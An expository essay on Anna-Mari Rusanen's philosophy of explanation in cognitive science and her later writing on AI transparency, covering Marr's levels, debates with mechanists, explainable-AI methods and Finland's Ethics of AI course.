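# Anna-Mari Rusanen on explaining AI systems and making them transparent

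## Who is Anna-Mari Rusanen, and where do these arguments appear?

Anna-Mari Rusanen is a Finnish philosopher of artificial intelligence and of cognitive science, the study of minds as systems that process information. Rusanen earned a doctorate at the University of Helsinki, became a university lecturer in cognitive science there, and also worked for Finland's Ministry of Finance as a senior specialist on the ethical and social aspects of AI. The academic papers, which date from 2016 or earlier, are about what counts as an explanation of a system that processes information. The later texts, mostly slides for Finnish officials and a free online course, are about what it takes to make an AI system transparent, which means letting someone get certain information about how it works.

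Rusanen publicly defended the dissertation *On Explaining Cognitive Phenomena* in the Faculty of Arts on 5 December 2014. Its introductory essay and five articles examine how far mechanistic explanation can be applied in the science of the mind. Mechanistic explanation accounts for what a system does by describing its parts, their activities and their organisation. The supervisors were Petri Ylikoski and Matti Sintonen. Ylikoski is also a co-author of work discussed below.

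Rusanen still held both the lectureship and the ministry post in March 2022, according to *Understanding the ethics of AI is a necessary civic skill*, an interview on the website of the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI). It is unclear whether Rusanen still holds either post. An undated version of the University of Helsinki's *Researchers specialised in artificial intelligence, data science and algorithms* lists Rusanen as a university lecturer and principal investigator working on AI philosophy, AI ethics and human-machine cognitive interaction. The version updated on 6 July 2026 has no entry with those fields, but the university warns that the list is only an overview, so this may not reflect a change in Rusanen's position.

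### Machine learning, black boxes and explainable AI

Early AI programs followed rules that programmers wrote by hand. This worked for chess, where the rules determine which moves are possible, but for little else. Lappi, Rusanen and Pekkanen (2018), in *Tekoäly ja ihmiskognitio* ("AI and human cognition"), point out that the best chess programs beat people only if the programs do not have to move the pieces themselves. Picking up a knight requires estimating size, weight, friction and distance, which the rules of chess do not cover.

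In machine learning, an algorithm builds an internal model from training data instead of relying on hand-written rules. The data are usually numbers that a researcher has selected and prepared, and the model is a compressed description of the regularities in them. The algorithm then applies the model to cases outside the training data. Deep learning is a form of machine learning that passes the data through many layers of processing, from a few to a few dozen in the systems that Lappi, Rusanen and Pekkanen considered. Such a system can learn a hierarchy of features that nobody has written in. In a board game, these might range from concrete features, such as the positions of the pieces, to abstract ones, such as the strategic balance of the whole position.

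The system's solutions need not resemble human thinking. Lappi, Rusanen and Pekkanen give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go purely by playing against itself and found strategies that people had missed in thousands of years of play. This is harmless in a game, but they also expected that machines that process information differently from people might come to decide on home loans or plan the treatment of dying patients. They thought this would raise legal and ethical questions about rights and responsibility.

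In *What is transparency?*, a page of the University of Helsinki's online course, the course team imagines an algorithm that refuses someone a social benefit. If the program consists of hand-written rules, a caseworker can trace the refusal to a particular line, perhaps one that sets a ceiling on income. If the program has instead learned from thousands of past decisions, the caseworker can see the inputs (salary, rent, household size) and the output (a refusal). But the program gets from one to the other using a great many numbers adjusted during training, and no single number need correspond to a reason the caseworker could give the applicant. Such a system is called a black box because people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot see or follow its inner workings. A company may create a black box by refusing to show its program, but the problem is harder when an official can see every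 number and still cannot follow what they do together.

In the 2019 slides *Läpinäkyvyydestä* ("On transparency"), Rusanen traces the black box debate to studies of technology and science in the late 1990s, among other sources. Rusanen dates the boom in machine learning and deep neural networks from 2012 and their broad application from about 2015, marking the second date with a question mark. Rusanen treats the systems' growing complexity as the important change in this history.

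Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that builds methods for explaining what AI models do and why. Its products include visualisations of what a network has learned, interactive interfaces, and explanations in words. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli observes that the field has had to put ease of interpretation ahead of completeness, and even ahead of realism, so an explanation can be easy to follow without being faithful to how the network computes its prediction. In the benefit case, an applicant might learn that income weighed most heavily, which could be useful to know but still fall well short of describing the computation. Some critics count this as a failing of the field, while Zerilli thinks the approach is broadly right. The dispute is about what makes a description of a system an explanation of it, a question Rusanen had worked on for years before writing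 about AI.

### The papers, 2007 to 2016

Rusanen wrote most of the early work with Otto Lappi, a cognitive scientist at Helsinki. Their first joint paper on the limits of mechanistic explanation appeared in the proceedings of the European Cognitive Science Conference in 2007. A chapter on Turing machines and causal mechanisms followed in 2011, with Lappi as first author, and a paper on how scientific models represent their targets in 2012. These three make up most of the dissertation. Rusanen wrote its other two articles alone, one on relevance, which was still under review in 2014, and one on conceptual change, the process in which better ideas replace a learner's intuitive ones. *On Computational Explanations* (2016), a peer-reviewed article in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, is the latest of the joint papers and the fullest statement of their arguments in a journal.

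Rusanen and Lappi together argue that some explanations in cognitive science explain a system by the task it solves, and that these are real explanations, not just descriptions. This is the argument that matters for later sections. In the preface to the dissertation, Rusanen calls the first three papers the result of a "common intellectual journey" and says they would have been far less without Lappi's knowledge of cognitive science.

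None of this is about AI transparency. Finland's national research register classes the 2016 article under psychology, philosophy and other humanities, and the examples that interested Rusanen in the dissertation were human ones, such as learning. But Rusanen describes a research tradition in which cognitive scientists break a complex information-processing task into simpler ones and then ask how a brain or a computer carries them out. An account of explanation that fits this practice should also be useful for artificial systems. That is a fairly natural inference, but neither the 2019 slides nor the course's page on transparency cites the papers with Lappi.

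A different paper from 2007 is closer to AI as engineers know it. The computer science bibliography dblp lists it under *Anna-Mari Rusanen*. She wrote it with Tarja Knuuttila and Timo Honkela about self-organising maps, a type of neural network, and they presented it at a conference on neural networks. The title describes the maps as "traveling computational templates", which suggests an interest in how a modelling tool moves from field to field rather than in how to explain a network's output to the person it affects.

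### A missing text and a magazine essay

The next item by date is cited as "Rusanen & Ylikoski 2017", without a title, on the course's page about transparency. The course team credits it with the idea of an algorithm autopsy, in which a system that has failed is examined to find the factors that caused the failure. Rusanen's dblp entry stops at 2016, but it also lacks the 2011 chapter and the 2014 article on conceptual change, so it may omit this item too. No title or text has been found elsewhere, and the item could be an article, a conference talk or a newspaper piece. The autopsy is among the more distinctive ideas connected with Rusanen's name, but readers have only a few sentences about it, which the course team put into a textbook some three years later.

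*Tekoäly ja ihmiskognitio*, the source of the chess and Go examples above, grew out of an event on AI and philosophy on 25 October 2017. It appeared in *Tieteessä tapahtuu*, a Finnish magazine about research, when Rusanen was a postdoctoral researcher. Lappi is again the first author, and Jami Pekkanen, then a doctoral student, is the third. It is an essay for general academic readers and reports no new results. The essay claims that cognitive science is the only field that looks at human and artificial systems from exactly the same point of view, as complex systems that process information. It concludes that the more a machine's intelligence differs from human intelligence, the more important it becomes to understand both in depth. The essay doesn't discuss transparency, but it already raises the worry behind it, and it shows Lappi and Rusanen, who also wrote the explanation papers, applying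 cognitive science directly to AI.

### The slides of November 2019

The earliest surviving texts in which Rusanen discusses AI transparency by name are two slide decks from consecutive days. *Läpinäkyvyydestä* has eight slides, most of them dated 13 November 2019. Its title slide lists both of Rusanen's employers, cognitive science at the University of Helsinki and JulkICT at the Ministry of Finance. This deck is the main source on who a system can be transparent to, and because Rusanen wrote it alone, it is also the most reliable guide to Rusanen's own view.

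JulkICT's *Tekoälyn läpinäkyvyys ja julkinen hallinto* (2019) ("The transparency of AI and public administration") is an eleven-slide deck for a meeting of the Digi arkeen advisory board on 14 November. It covers what Finnish and European law requires of public bodies and contains hardly any philosophy. It ends with two names, Rusanen and Juuso Ouli, both with ministry addresses, but doesn't show which of them wrote which part.

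Rusanen's slides consist of headings, fragments and questions, several of them unanswered, without the connecting argument a speaker would have supplied aloud. A reader can tell which distinctions Rusanen drew, but often has to reconstruct how Rusanen would have defended them.

### The Ethics of AI course

The course has the largest audience of any of these texts and the most complicated authorship. It began with questions from students. Rusanen had been teaching the philosophy of AI as an elective within cognitive science when, as Rusanen told FCAI, "suddenly people started to flock to this elective philosophy course". Rusanen's ministry post began at about the same time, and officials there asked the same questions as the students. Rusanen recalled that there was no current teaching material on the effects of AI on society, though "there were endless questions about the topic".

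In late winter 2019, Teemu Roos, FCAI's head of education, and Patrik Floréen, its manager of external relations, approached Rusanen with the idea of an online course. She had made such material before and took the lead. Planning and production took almost a year, so the November 2019 slides date from between the first idea and the launch. Elements of AI, an earlier Helsinki course by Roos and collaborators, had already made the format familiar.

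The course opened in English on 27 November 2020, with Finnish and Swedish versions to follow. FCAI's *The Ethics of AI online course urges us to consider what technology* (2020) describes seven sections built around practical cases from the partners, which are the cities of Helsinki, Amsterdam and London, and the Ministry of Finance. One Helsinki case is about whether a city should use residents' health data to identify those at high risk of heart disease and invite them for check-ups. Students need no coding skills, though the organisers recommend some familiarity with machine learning. Rusanen told FCAI that the team wanted the course to serve both officials and business staff without a technical background and technically strong people who had never studied society. The team left out video so that people could take the course on a phone or over a slow connection.

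In 2021 the course drew more than 2,000 active students, and more than 60,000 people browsed its material. FCAI does not say how many finished the course or how many reached the part on transparency.

The University of Helsinki names two responsible teachers for the course, Rusanen and the computer scientist Jukka K. Nurminen. The other main contributors are Santeri Räisänen, a doctoral student in science and technology studies, Sasu Tarkoma, who headed the computer science department, and Saara Halmetoja, whom FCAI credits as the illustrator. FCAI calls Rusanen the person in charge of the content, but the page on transparency has no byline, so its text can only be credited to the team. Some of its sentences closely resemble the 2019 slides. In both texts, understanding depends on culture and on algorithmic literacy, a person's basic knowledge of how algorithms work and are used. Rusanen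 probably helped write those passages, though this is inferred from the resemblance.

### After 2020

Rusanen's writing on transparency seems to stop with the course. The only later text found, *Tekoäly tieteenalojen dialogissa* (2021) ("AI in a dialogue between disciplines"), does not discuss explainability. It is Rusanen's short introduction to a set of magazine articles by members of a national expert group on AI and digitalisation research. The Ministry of Finance had set up the group in 2020, and Rusanen was its general secretary. The essay repeats a point from 2018 in nearly the same words, that AI research aims at intelligent systems in general and not at copies of human ones. In 2018 Rusanen concluded from the differences between people and machines that both needed to be understood more deeply, but in 2021 she concluded that research was needed on how they work together.

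Interviews add a little. In April 2021, in FCAI's *What are the ethics of artificial intelligence?*, Rusanen said that "we should all develop AI literacy". A year later, FCAI asked how much citizens ought to understand about algorithms. Rusanen answered "at least enough to understand how they are used", so that they can judge whether the direction of development is good or bad. This modest standard concerns the use of algorithms more than their inner workings. An undated conference page, MyData's *Anna-Mari Rusanen*, announces an appearance in a session on ethical and inclusive AI but provides no text. No paper, chapter or recorded talk by Rusanen on explainability from 2021 to 2026 has been found. The known arguments therefore all predate the spread of chatbots from late 2022. They concern systems of the 2010s, mainly programs that sort cases and make or prepare decisions about people.

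## What does it take to explain a system that processes information?

For a long time philosophers took physics as their model and held that explaining an event meant deriving it from a general law. In the 1970s and 1980s William Bechtel and others pointed out that this fits biology badly, because biologists usually explain a complex system by building a model of one mechanism. Rusanen and Lappi (2007), in *The Limits of Mechanistic Explanation in Neurocognitive Sciences*, use the heart as their example. The heart maintains blood pressure and circulation because its fibres contract and a neural mechanism synchronises the contractions. A description of the heart's parts, their activities and their organisation explains how it pumps.

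Philosophers call this kind of mechanistic explanation constitutive, because it explains what a whole does by what it consists of. In the mid-2000s Gualtiero Piccinini, a philosopher of computation, proposed that computational explanations work in the same way. In his view, we explain a computer or a brain by describing the mechanism's inputs, outputs and sometimes its internal states as strings of symbols, and by giving the rule that produces the outputs. Rusanen and Lappi accepted that this account covers much of cognitive science, but not all of it.

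### Marr's three levels

Their reason comes from the vision scientist David Marr, whose book *Vision* (1982) distinguished three levels at which one can study a system that processes information. The computational level concerns what task the system performs and why its way of mapping inputs to outputs suits that task. The algorithmic level concerns which representations the system uses and the steps by which it transforms them. The implementation level concerns how neurons, transistors or other physical parts carry out those steps. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) repeats Marr's comparison with birds, in which aerodynamics and lift explain why birds can fly, while feathers, muscles and bones explain how they do it.

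Rusanen and Lappi's simplest example is addition. Suppose a machine receives 27 and 45 and returns 72. At the computational level, its task is to map two numbers to their sum. Marr asked why a cash register should add and not, say, multiply. It should add because the total should not depend on the order of the goods, and buying nothing should cost nothing. Rusanen and Lappi ask the narrower question of why a particular procedure for manipulating numerals is appropriate. They answer that it is appropriate if it follows the rules of addition.

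At the algorithmic level, there are several such procedures. To add 27 and 45, a machine that uses decimal numerals adds 7 and 5, writes 2, carries 1, and then adds 2, 4 and the carried 1 to get 7, which gives 72. A machine that uses binary numerals follows different rules for carrying. It adds 11011 and 101101 to get 1001000, which is also 72. At the implementation level, either procedure could run on cogs or on transistors.

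The task also determines what counts as an error. If a worn cog makes the machine return 71, the machine still obeys the same physics, and the answer is wrong only because the task is addition. In the dissertation, Rusanen counts this kind of normativity among the reasons to doubt that mechanistic explanation covers everything in cognitive science. Cognitive systems tend to look for good solutions, and it is unclear how well a list of parts and activities can capture what makes a solution good.

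### The argument of 2007

The main argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. In a constitutive mechanistic explanation, lower-level parts always explain a higher-level phenomenon.
2. In cognitive science, the task a system performs sometimes explains facts about its lower-level parts.
3. So some explanations in cognitive science are not constitutive mechanistic explanations.

The first premise comes from the mechanists themselves. Carl Craver, a leading mechanist, describes constitutive explanations as "inward and downward looking". Rusanen and Lappi support the second premise with examples, the best of which come from Marr.

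The Necker cube is a line drawing of a transparent cube that seems to flip between two orientations. Part of the explanation must be a neural network in the brain with two stable states. But Marr thought few people would be satisfied with an explanation that didn't mention that the flat drawing has two equally plausible three-dimensional interpretations. According to Rusanen and Lappi, the task of recovering a solid object from a flat image explains why the brain has such a network.

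Marr's other case is the random-dot stereogram, a pair of dot patterns, one for each eye, that produces an impression of depth when the visual system matches the dots correctly. Marr analysed the matching problem and derived a few rules that any suitable algorithm should follow. One is that a dot in one image should match only one dot in the other, because a point on a surface is in one place at a time. These rules exclude some algorithms that look plausible at first, so they help explain why a visual system uses the algorithm it does.

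Rusanen and Lappi also give an argument that does not depend on direction. Mechanistic explanations cite causes, and a task is not a cause. The rules of addition, for example, do not move the cogs of an adding machine. Rusanen and Lappi describe the task as an abstract structure that governs the mechanism, "but not causally".

In the dissertation, Rusanen admits a weakness in the argument from direction. Craver also recognises contextual explanations, which explain what a part does by its place in a larger mechanism. The 2007 paper had set these aside. If computational explanations are contextual, Rusanen writes, "our argument would fail", because an explanation could run from the whole to the part and still be mechanistic. Rusanen replies that the larger mechanism in a contextual explanation exists in space and time, whereas the abstract task in a computational explanation does not.

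This reply is reasonable, but it makes the direction of explanation much less important. One can explain why a heart valve opens only one way by pointing out that blood has to circulate in one direction, but this doesn't put the heart beyond mechanistic explanation. The 2016 article defends the remaining claim, that tasks are abstract and still explain something.

### Formal dependencies and mechanism sketches

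In 2016 Rusanen and Lappi argued that computational explanations are genuine explanations and that they track formal, non-causal dependencies. An adding machine is a simpler example than any of theirs. A machine that adds multi-digit numerals column by column has to pass a carry from one column to the next. It would not have to if its task were to write down the larger digit in each column. What the machine must keep track of depends on its task, whatever it is made of, and we can work this out without changing any of its parts.

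They needed this claim to answer an objection from Piccinini and Craver. According to Bechtel and Shagrir's (2015) survey of readings of Marr, Piccinini and Craver regard accounts at the computational and algorithmic levels as "elliptical or incomplete mechanistic explanations", or sketches of a mechanism with gaps for neuroscience to fill in. The philosopher Marcin Miłkowski raised a related worry, that a statement of the task only describes what needs explaining.

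Rusanen uses a test from the philosopher James Woodward, by which a genuine explanation covers both how a system behaves and how it would behave if conditions were different. Woodward developed the test for causes. Rusanen extends it to formal dependencies, drawing on Petri Ylikoski, who allows that explanatory dependencies can be causal, constitutive or formal. A theory of the task passes if it explains why this task creates this requirement rather than another, and what a different task would require.

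I think this answers Miłkowski, at least in cases like the carry. It also shows what is wrong with the word "sketch", since adding details about cogs would not improve the explanation of why addition needs carrying. But this answer depends on treating a mathematical relation as a real dependence, and Jaakko Kuorikoski, who has written with Ylikoski on explanatory power, doubts that this can be done.

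In a talk abstract, Kuorikoski argues that abstract dependencies do not easily qualify as dependence in the world, and that a mathematical "explanation" mostly improves our understanding of our own systems of reasoning. On that view, we learn something about numerals from the carry example but nothing further about the machine.

*Limitative computational explanations* examines explanations of why a computer cannot solve certain problems, either in principle or in practice. It concludes that they are not causal, which supports Rusanen and Lappi. But it also concludes that Woodward's approach does not fit these explanations, so the case for non-causal explanation may have to do without the test that Rusanen relies on.

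### The charge of chauvinism

Piccinini and the philosopher David Kaplan also accused Rusanen and Lappi of "computational chauvinism", the view that one can construct and confirm explanations of human cognition without regard to how the brain carries it out. Kaplan added that Marr did not think every algorithm with the right inputs and outputs explains a given brain equally well. In the dissertation, Rusanen agrees with Kaplan about algorithms, but replies that his point concerns how a particular system performs a task, and so lies outside the computational level. She accepts the "chauvinist" label if it means that a theory of the task is logically independent of its implementation.

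The reply deals with Kaplan's point about algorithms but covers confirmation less fully. A scientist can write a theory of depth vision without knowing anything about neurons, but needs evidence about the brain and its surroundings to show that a certain brain area performs that task and not a similar one. In *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, Shagrir and Bechtel argue that working out what a mechanism must do in its environment often takes detailed empirical research, and that scientists often revise their account of the phenomenon while studying the mechanism.

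By 2016 Rusanen and Lappi had rejected the label "chauvinism" and narrowed their claim. They defended independence only for formulating individual hypotheses, and granted that computational neuroscience as a whole could not stay separate from the rest of science in the long run. They said that some explanations in current science fit Marr's use of "computational", without claiming that his use was the correct one. They also noted that Piccinini had begun to allow for adequate computational explanations that are not mechanistic, so the two sides were closer by then than the label suggests.

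An email exchange with Rusanen also prompted Piccinini's undated blog post *Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels*, which calls Marr's distinction "a mess". Piccinini objects that real systems have many more than three levels. A computer has processors made of smaller units, which consist of logic circuits, which consist of logic gates. At each level, one can ask what the thing computes, by what algorithm, and how its parts carry it out. Piccinini considers Marr's computational level just a statement of function, like saying that the lungs exchange oxygen for carbon dioxide. In his view, explanation starts with a description of how the system fulfils that function.

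The point about many levels is right, but it barely weakens Rusanen and Lappi's view, which already allowed for more than three levels as long as one was Marr's computational level. The comparison with the lungs is a more serious objection. Basileios Kroustallis, a commenter on the post, gives the best answer to it, which is that Marr also includes physical constraints from outside the system in his theories, such as the continuity of surfaces, and tries to prove that these are necessary and sufficient for the process. A bare statement of function includes no such constraints or proof. Aliya Rumana has since developed the similar idea that a mechanism suits a task when its properties satisfy all the constraints the task imposes.

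### Explanation and understanding

The mechanists also disagree among themselves about what explains a phenomenon. Craver defends the ontic view, that the mechanism itself explains it, regardless of what scientists know or want. Rusanen attributes the epistemic view to Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen. On this view, explaining is a cognitive activity, and a mechanism explains nothing until someone represents it, for example with a model. Rusanen stresses that both sides require the description to match a real mechanism.

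The dissertation does not apply this dispute to AI, but the consequences are fairly clear. On the ontic view, the numbers and operations inside the benefit program would explain a refusal even if no human being could understand them. On the epistemic view, an explanation has to be something a person could in principle use, but a clear and satisfying account would still fail if it misdescribed the program.

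Woodward's test can be used to check whether someone has understood a system. A caseworker who can say correctly what the program would have done with a lower income or a larger household understands something about it, even if they have read little or none of the code. Without being able to do this, they might feel that the matter is clear and still understand nothing. Counterfactual explanations of single decisions use the same kind of what-if question.

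Craver concedes that a description that included every relevant factor would be "utterly unilluminating to human beings", so somebody has to choose what to leave out. Rusanen distinguishes two standards for that choice. A detail might count as relevant because the person using the model judges it to be, or because it actually helps with the purpose at hand, whether or not anyone notices. Rusanen prefers the second, since a person can judge that a model captures the right causes and be wrong. An explanation can then suit a purpose without being a matter of opinion, though how much of it a given person can understand is a separate question.

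### What carries over to AI

To explain a system mechanistically, an investigator must break it down into parts that each do something intelligible. In her dissertation, Rusanen follows Bechtel in warning that in some neural networks, no part's activity can be described in terms of what the whole network does. It was therefore an open question how far anyone could explain such networks mechanistically.

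Rusanen's 2021 essay on AI across disciplines uses the history of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to argue for cooperation between fields. It traces the idea to the behaviourist psychologists of the early twentieth century, whose work computer scientists and mathematicians turned into algorithms in the 1970s and 1980s. The essay does not take the question of explanation further. Rusanen, Lappi, Pekkanen and Jesse Kuokkanen also wrote a chapter on representations and reinforcement learning algorithms for Panu Raatikainen's collection *Tekoäly, ihminen ja yhteiskunta* (2021) ("AI, human beings and society"). Another philosopher, Arto Laitinen, wrote that book's chapter on the black box problem and the right to an explanation.

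The philosophers Budding and Zednik (2024) also make the connection in *Does Explainable AI Need Cognitive Models?*, arguing that XAI should borrow its strategy from cognitive science, though they do not cite Rusanen or Lappi. They start from the premises that to trust an AI system, people must be able both to predict its behaviour and to intervene on it, and that the established methods usually provide only one of these abilities.

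Some methods start from a system's behaviour. LIME makes small changes to an input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. It may indicate that pointy ears led a network to label a picture "cat", but the network may not represent ears. Other methods examine the network's internal parts. Feature optimisation creates artificial images that activate a chosen node as strongly as possible, and researchers have used it to find nodes that respond to curves. But a node that responds to ears may play no causal role in producing the label "cat".

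Budding and Zednik want models of the intermediate process that fit both the system's behaviour and its internal structure. They see first examples in two newer methods. One is mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers look for the structures in a network responsible for a particular ability. One team found that language models contain "induction heads", which search the earlier text for the current word and make the word that followed it there more likely to come next. When the team disabled these heads, the models became much worse at learning from examples in the text.

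The other method, causal abstraction analysis, starts with a guess at the algorithm. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and researchers guess that it adds the first two and then adds the third to the result. They look for a place in the network that holds the intermediate sum. They then give the network 1, 2 and 4, and replace the intermediate 3 with the 8 it computed when the first two numbers were 5 and 3. If the guess is right, the network should now answer 12. Budding and Zednik leave open whether either method will scale to very large models.

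These models belong to Marr's algorithmic level, where Rusanen and Lappi had always accepted causal explanation. So the proposal supports the part of their view that the mechanists share, but does not address the disputed part.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, do address the dispute. They name Rusanen and Lappi's 2016 article among the works that deny that computational explanation is causal, and they take the opposite side. In their account, a network $L$ implements an algorithm $H$ only if interventions on the two match:

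$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $i$ is a change made to the network, $\omega(i)$ is the corresponding change to the algorithm, and $\tau$ translates the network's states into the algorithm's. Woodward's test, applied to the inside of a neural network, requires that changing the network and then translating the result give the same answer as changing the algorithm directly.

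Part of the disagreement is verbal, because Geiger and colleagues use "computational explanation" for roughly what Rusanen and Lappi call algorithmic explanation. But the evidence from Geiger and colleagues bears on Rusanen's warning about decomposition. One network had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, which could be "same" or "different". Researchers could not match the expected algorithm to groups of individual neurons, but they found it after rotating a layer's activity onto new axes that each combine many neurons. So a network can have intelligible parts that don't correspond to individual neurons.

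But if researchers may use any translation they like, a network that solves a task counts, under fairly weak assumptions, as implementing every algorithm that solves it. Geiger and colleagues respond that a useful explanation should also predict what the system will do in new cases, and that good explanations suit the goals and limitations of the people who use them. Their response brings back part of the epistemic view, even though researchers can inspect the system's causal structure.

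Marr's levels have become a common way to sort research on language models. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) places prompting experiments at the computational level and mechanistic interpretability at the implementation level, with the two meeting at the algorithmic level. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) also sorts the field by Marr's levels, and argues that existing approaches explain only part of how the models work, and only for their simpler abilities. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, applies the mechanists' account directly and finds that it can uncover things traditional XAI techniques miss.

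The computational level can also show that an AI system's task differs from the one people assume it has, a use Rusanen and Lappi do not mention. Training gave the benefit program the task of reproducing past decisions, though an official may assume that its task is to work out who is entitled to the benefit. If caseworkers used to refuse some group unfairly, a program that goes on refusing them is doing its task well, and searching for a faulty part will not explain the refusals. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* similarly treats what a network learned to approximate in training as part of the explanation of its behaviour.

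But knowing the task does not fully explain a single refusal. Rusanen and Lappi themselves noted in 2016 that a human and a robot can have exactly the same computational explanation, however different their algorithms, hardware and history. Similarly, two benefit programs could share the task of reproducing past decisions while one relied mainly on income and the other on the applicant's postcode. Someone has to study the algorithm to find out whether income or postcode led to a refusal.

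## To whom can an AI system be transparent?

Finding out whether income or postcode led to a refusal requires studying the benefit program's algorithm. Few people can do that, and the applicant is rarely one of them. Rusanen therefore asks, in the slides of 13 November 2019, both what transparency is and to whom a system is transparent.

### Essential and epistemic transparency

Essential transparency concerns whether anyone can see into a system at all. Rusanen's examples of systems that nobody can see into, even in principle, are certain deep neural networks and perhaps certain kinds of computation. Epistemic transparency, or *hahmotettavuus* (roughly "graspability"), concerns how transparent a system is to a particular agent, what that agent needs to grasp it, and how to make it more transparent to them. For example, a caseworker who doesn't read code may be unable to understand a program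 of hand-written rules, even if it is fully open to inspection.

The slide credits the distinction to the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys. But Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, an article that appeared in print in 2009, draws the line elsewhere. It defines two kinds of opacity:

- A process is epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know all the elements of the process that matter for knowledge.
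- A process is essentially epistemically opaque to an agent if the agent's nature makes it impossible to know all those elements.

Both definitions mention an agent. Humphreys had computer simulations in mind, whose computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice. The obstacle comes from human limits, so a different kind of agent might not face it.

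The slides therefore draw the distinction differently from Humphreys. For him, essential opacity is a special case of epistemic opacity, as San Pedro points out in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*. On the slides, essential transparency seems to depend on the system alone, and only epistemic transparency involves the agent. Perhaps "nobody can see inside" means "no human being can". But the two categories would then overlap, because Rusanen's list of what epistemic transparency depends on begins with limits that all human beings share, which are what Humphreys means by an agent's nature.

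Humphreys's version seems better for AI. A neural network's engineers can see all its numbers without being able to follow them, and whether someone can follow something always depends on the person.

San Pedro adds that both kinds of opacity come in degrees. A caseworker who takes a programming course reduces the first kind. The agent's capacities limit how far study can reduce the second.

### What a person can grasp

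Rusanen, as a cognition researcher, lists the factors that affect epistemic transparency. One is the way all people process information, which is limited by memory, perception, attention, reasoning and language. A person can keep a rule with three conditions in mind, but not a thousand weighted numbers. People generally understand a system better if its processing resembles, or can be translated into, processing that is familiar to them. Individuals also differ in culture (including language, concepts and conventions), learning and expertise, and algorithmic literacy.

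Rusanen does not explain "translated" in the slides, but she does in a magazine article, *Pikseleitä, kohinaa ja haurautta* ("Pixels, noise and brittleness"; Rusanen 2019). It appeared in that year's third issue of *niin & näin*, a Finnish philosophy magazine, so it probably came out a little before the slides. The article discusses adversarial examples, which are inputs that machines misclassify and people do not. In one experiment, added noise made a network that had learned to recognise pandas classify them as gibbons. In another, a psychedelic sticker made a network classify bananas as toasters.

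Rusanen argues that these networks are not malfunctioning. Training rewards accuracy, so a network uses any statistical regularity that raises its accuracy, even one that people can't notice. Rusanen rejects some researchers' conclusion that people would have to "see" like the machine to interpret it fully, which would make it a black box in principle. In Rusanen's comparison, a scientist can study how a cat's visual system represents colour without sharing the cat's experience. The scientist needs only a model of those representations and an exact way of measuring them, and the same is true for a neural network. Interpreting a system in this sense means translating from one formal language into another. The result is always somewhat uncertain, because more than one model will fit the observations.

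This argument leaves fewer systems opaque in principle than the slide suggests. The article also separates three terms that many writers conflate. Interpretability concerns describing or grasping a system, transparency concerns simulating it step by step, and explainability concerns answering "why" and "how" questions about it. Rusanen thinks explainability is the hard problem with adversarial examples. Researchers can change individual neurons and observe the effects, but they will not learn from this why the network is solving this optimisation problem and not another. For that, she expects, they will also need to identify formal dependencies. So Rusanen did apply the theory of explanation from her papers with Lappi to neural networks, in a text she wrote alone, although neither the slides nor the course does.

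### Programmers, users, officials and legislators

How much transparency is enough depends on the task. For computer scientists, Rusanen raises the questions of what transparency means and how to increase it technically. One technique is "dissection", in which researchers manipulate a network's internal units and observe the effects. Users do not understand applications in terms of algorithms at all, and Rusanen asks whether comprehensibility might be the right standard for them.

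The slides have less on the other two roles. An authority that relies on a system must act transparently and therefore traceably, so an official must be able to reconstruct how a decision was made. Legislators appear only in a heading that contrasts transparency for users, officials and legislators with transparency for coders. Presumably a legislator voting on automated benefit decisions needs to know what errors such programs can make and who could detect them, but not the weights of any one program.

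On one slide, Rusanen moves from transparency to a principle of "you know what you are doing", which she does not define. The points below the heading are about making systems easier to grasp, either by making them more familiar or by educating people, so the principle seems to set a standard for the person instead of the system. Drivers need not understand combustion, but they should know that braking takes longer on ice. Likewise, an official should know what the benefit program learned from, in which cases it tends to fail, and what it means to sign a decision it has prepared.

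This is a sensible standard for people who operate a system, and it is much easier to meet than full transparency. It fits the refused applicant badly, because the applicant doesn't use the program. Rusanen does raise the applicant's side in the slides, under user characteristics and inclusion, but the principle doesn't address it.

### Three senses of transparency

The University of Helsinki's online course distinguishes three meanings of transparency instead of sorting it by role. The first is a property of a system, which concerns how far anyone can understand its inner workings "in theory". The second is comprehensibility, where the people affected by a decision get an explanation they can understand. The third is openness as a social ideal, as when an authority publishes how it works without being asked.

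The course team divides the first sense into three parts without giving examples, but the benefit program can supply them:

- **Simulatability** is an understanding of how the model as a whole functions. If the program refuses everyone above an income ceiling that rises with household size, a caseworker can work through any application on paper and get the program's answer. This is what Rusanen's magazine article calls full transparency.
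- **Decomposability** is an understanding of the individual components. A program might add points for each child and subtract points for income and savings. Each component makes sense by itself, even if there are far too many for anyone to add up by hand.
- **Algorithmic transparency** is the visibility of the algorithms. The agency might publish the procedure by which the program learned from past decisions. Everyone could then inspect the procedure and still have no idea what the program had learned.

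These can come apart, so it is not very informative to call a system transparent without saying in which respect.

### The code of a lottery

The course team doubts that publishing code helps, since most people cannot read it. As an example, the page includes about thirty lines of a program that draws a random sample, with no explanation of where they come from.

They almost certainly come from Finland's basic income experiment of 2017–2018. According to Tietotarjotin's *Evaluation of the Finnish Basic Income Experiment*, the benefits agency Kela randomly selected 2,000 people aged 25 to 58 who were receiving unemployment benefits from it in November 2016. They received an unconditional basic income, and everyone else on those benefits formed the control group. The printed program also draws 2,000 people by simple random sampling and puts the rest in a reference group. It labels the groups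 K and V, the initials of *kokeiluryhmä* and *verrokkiryhmä*, the terms for them in the Finnish law. Rusanen also knew the case, since the deck that JulkICT presented on 14 November 2019 ends with it and links to Kela's code. Only a line-by-line comparison with Kela's version could confirm the source for certain.

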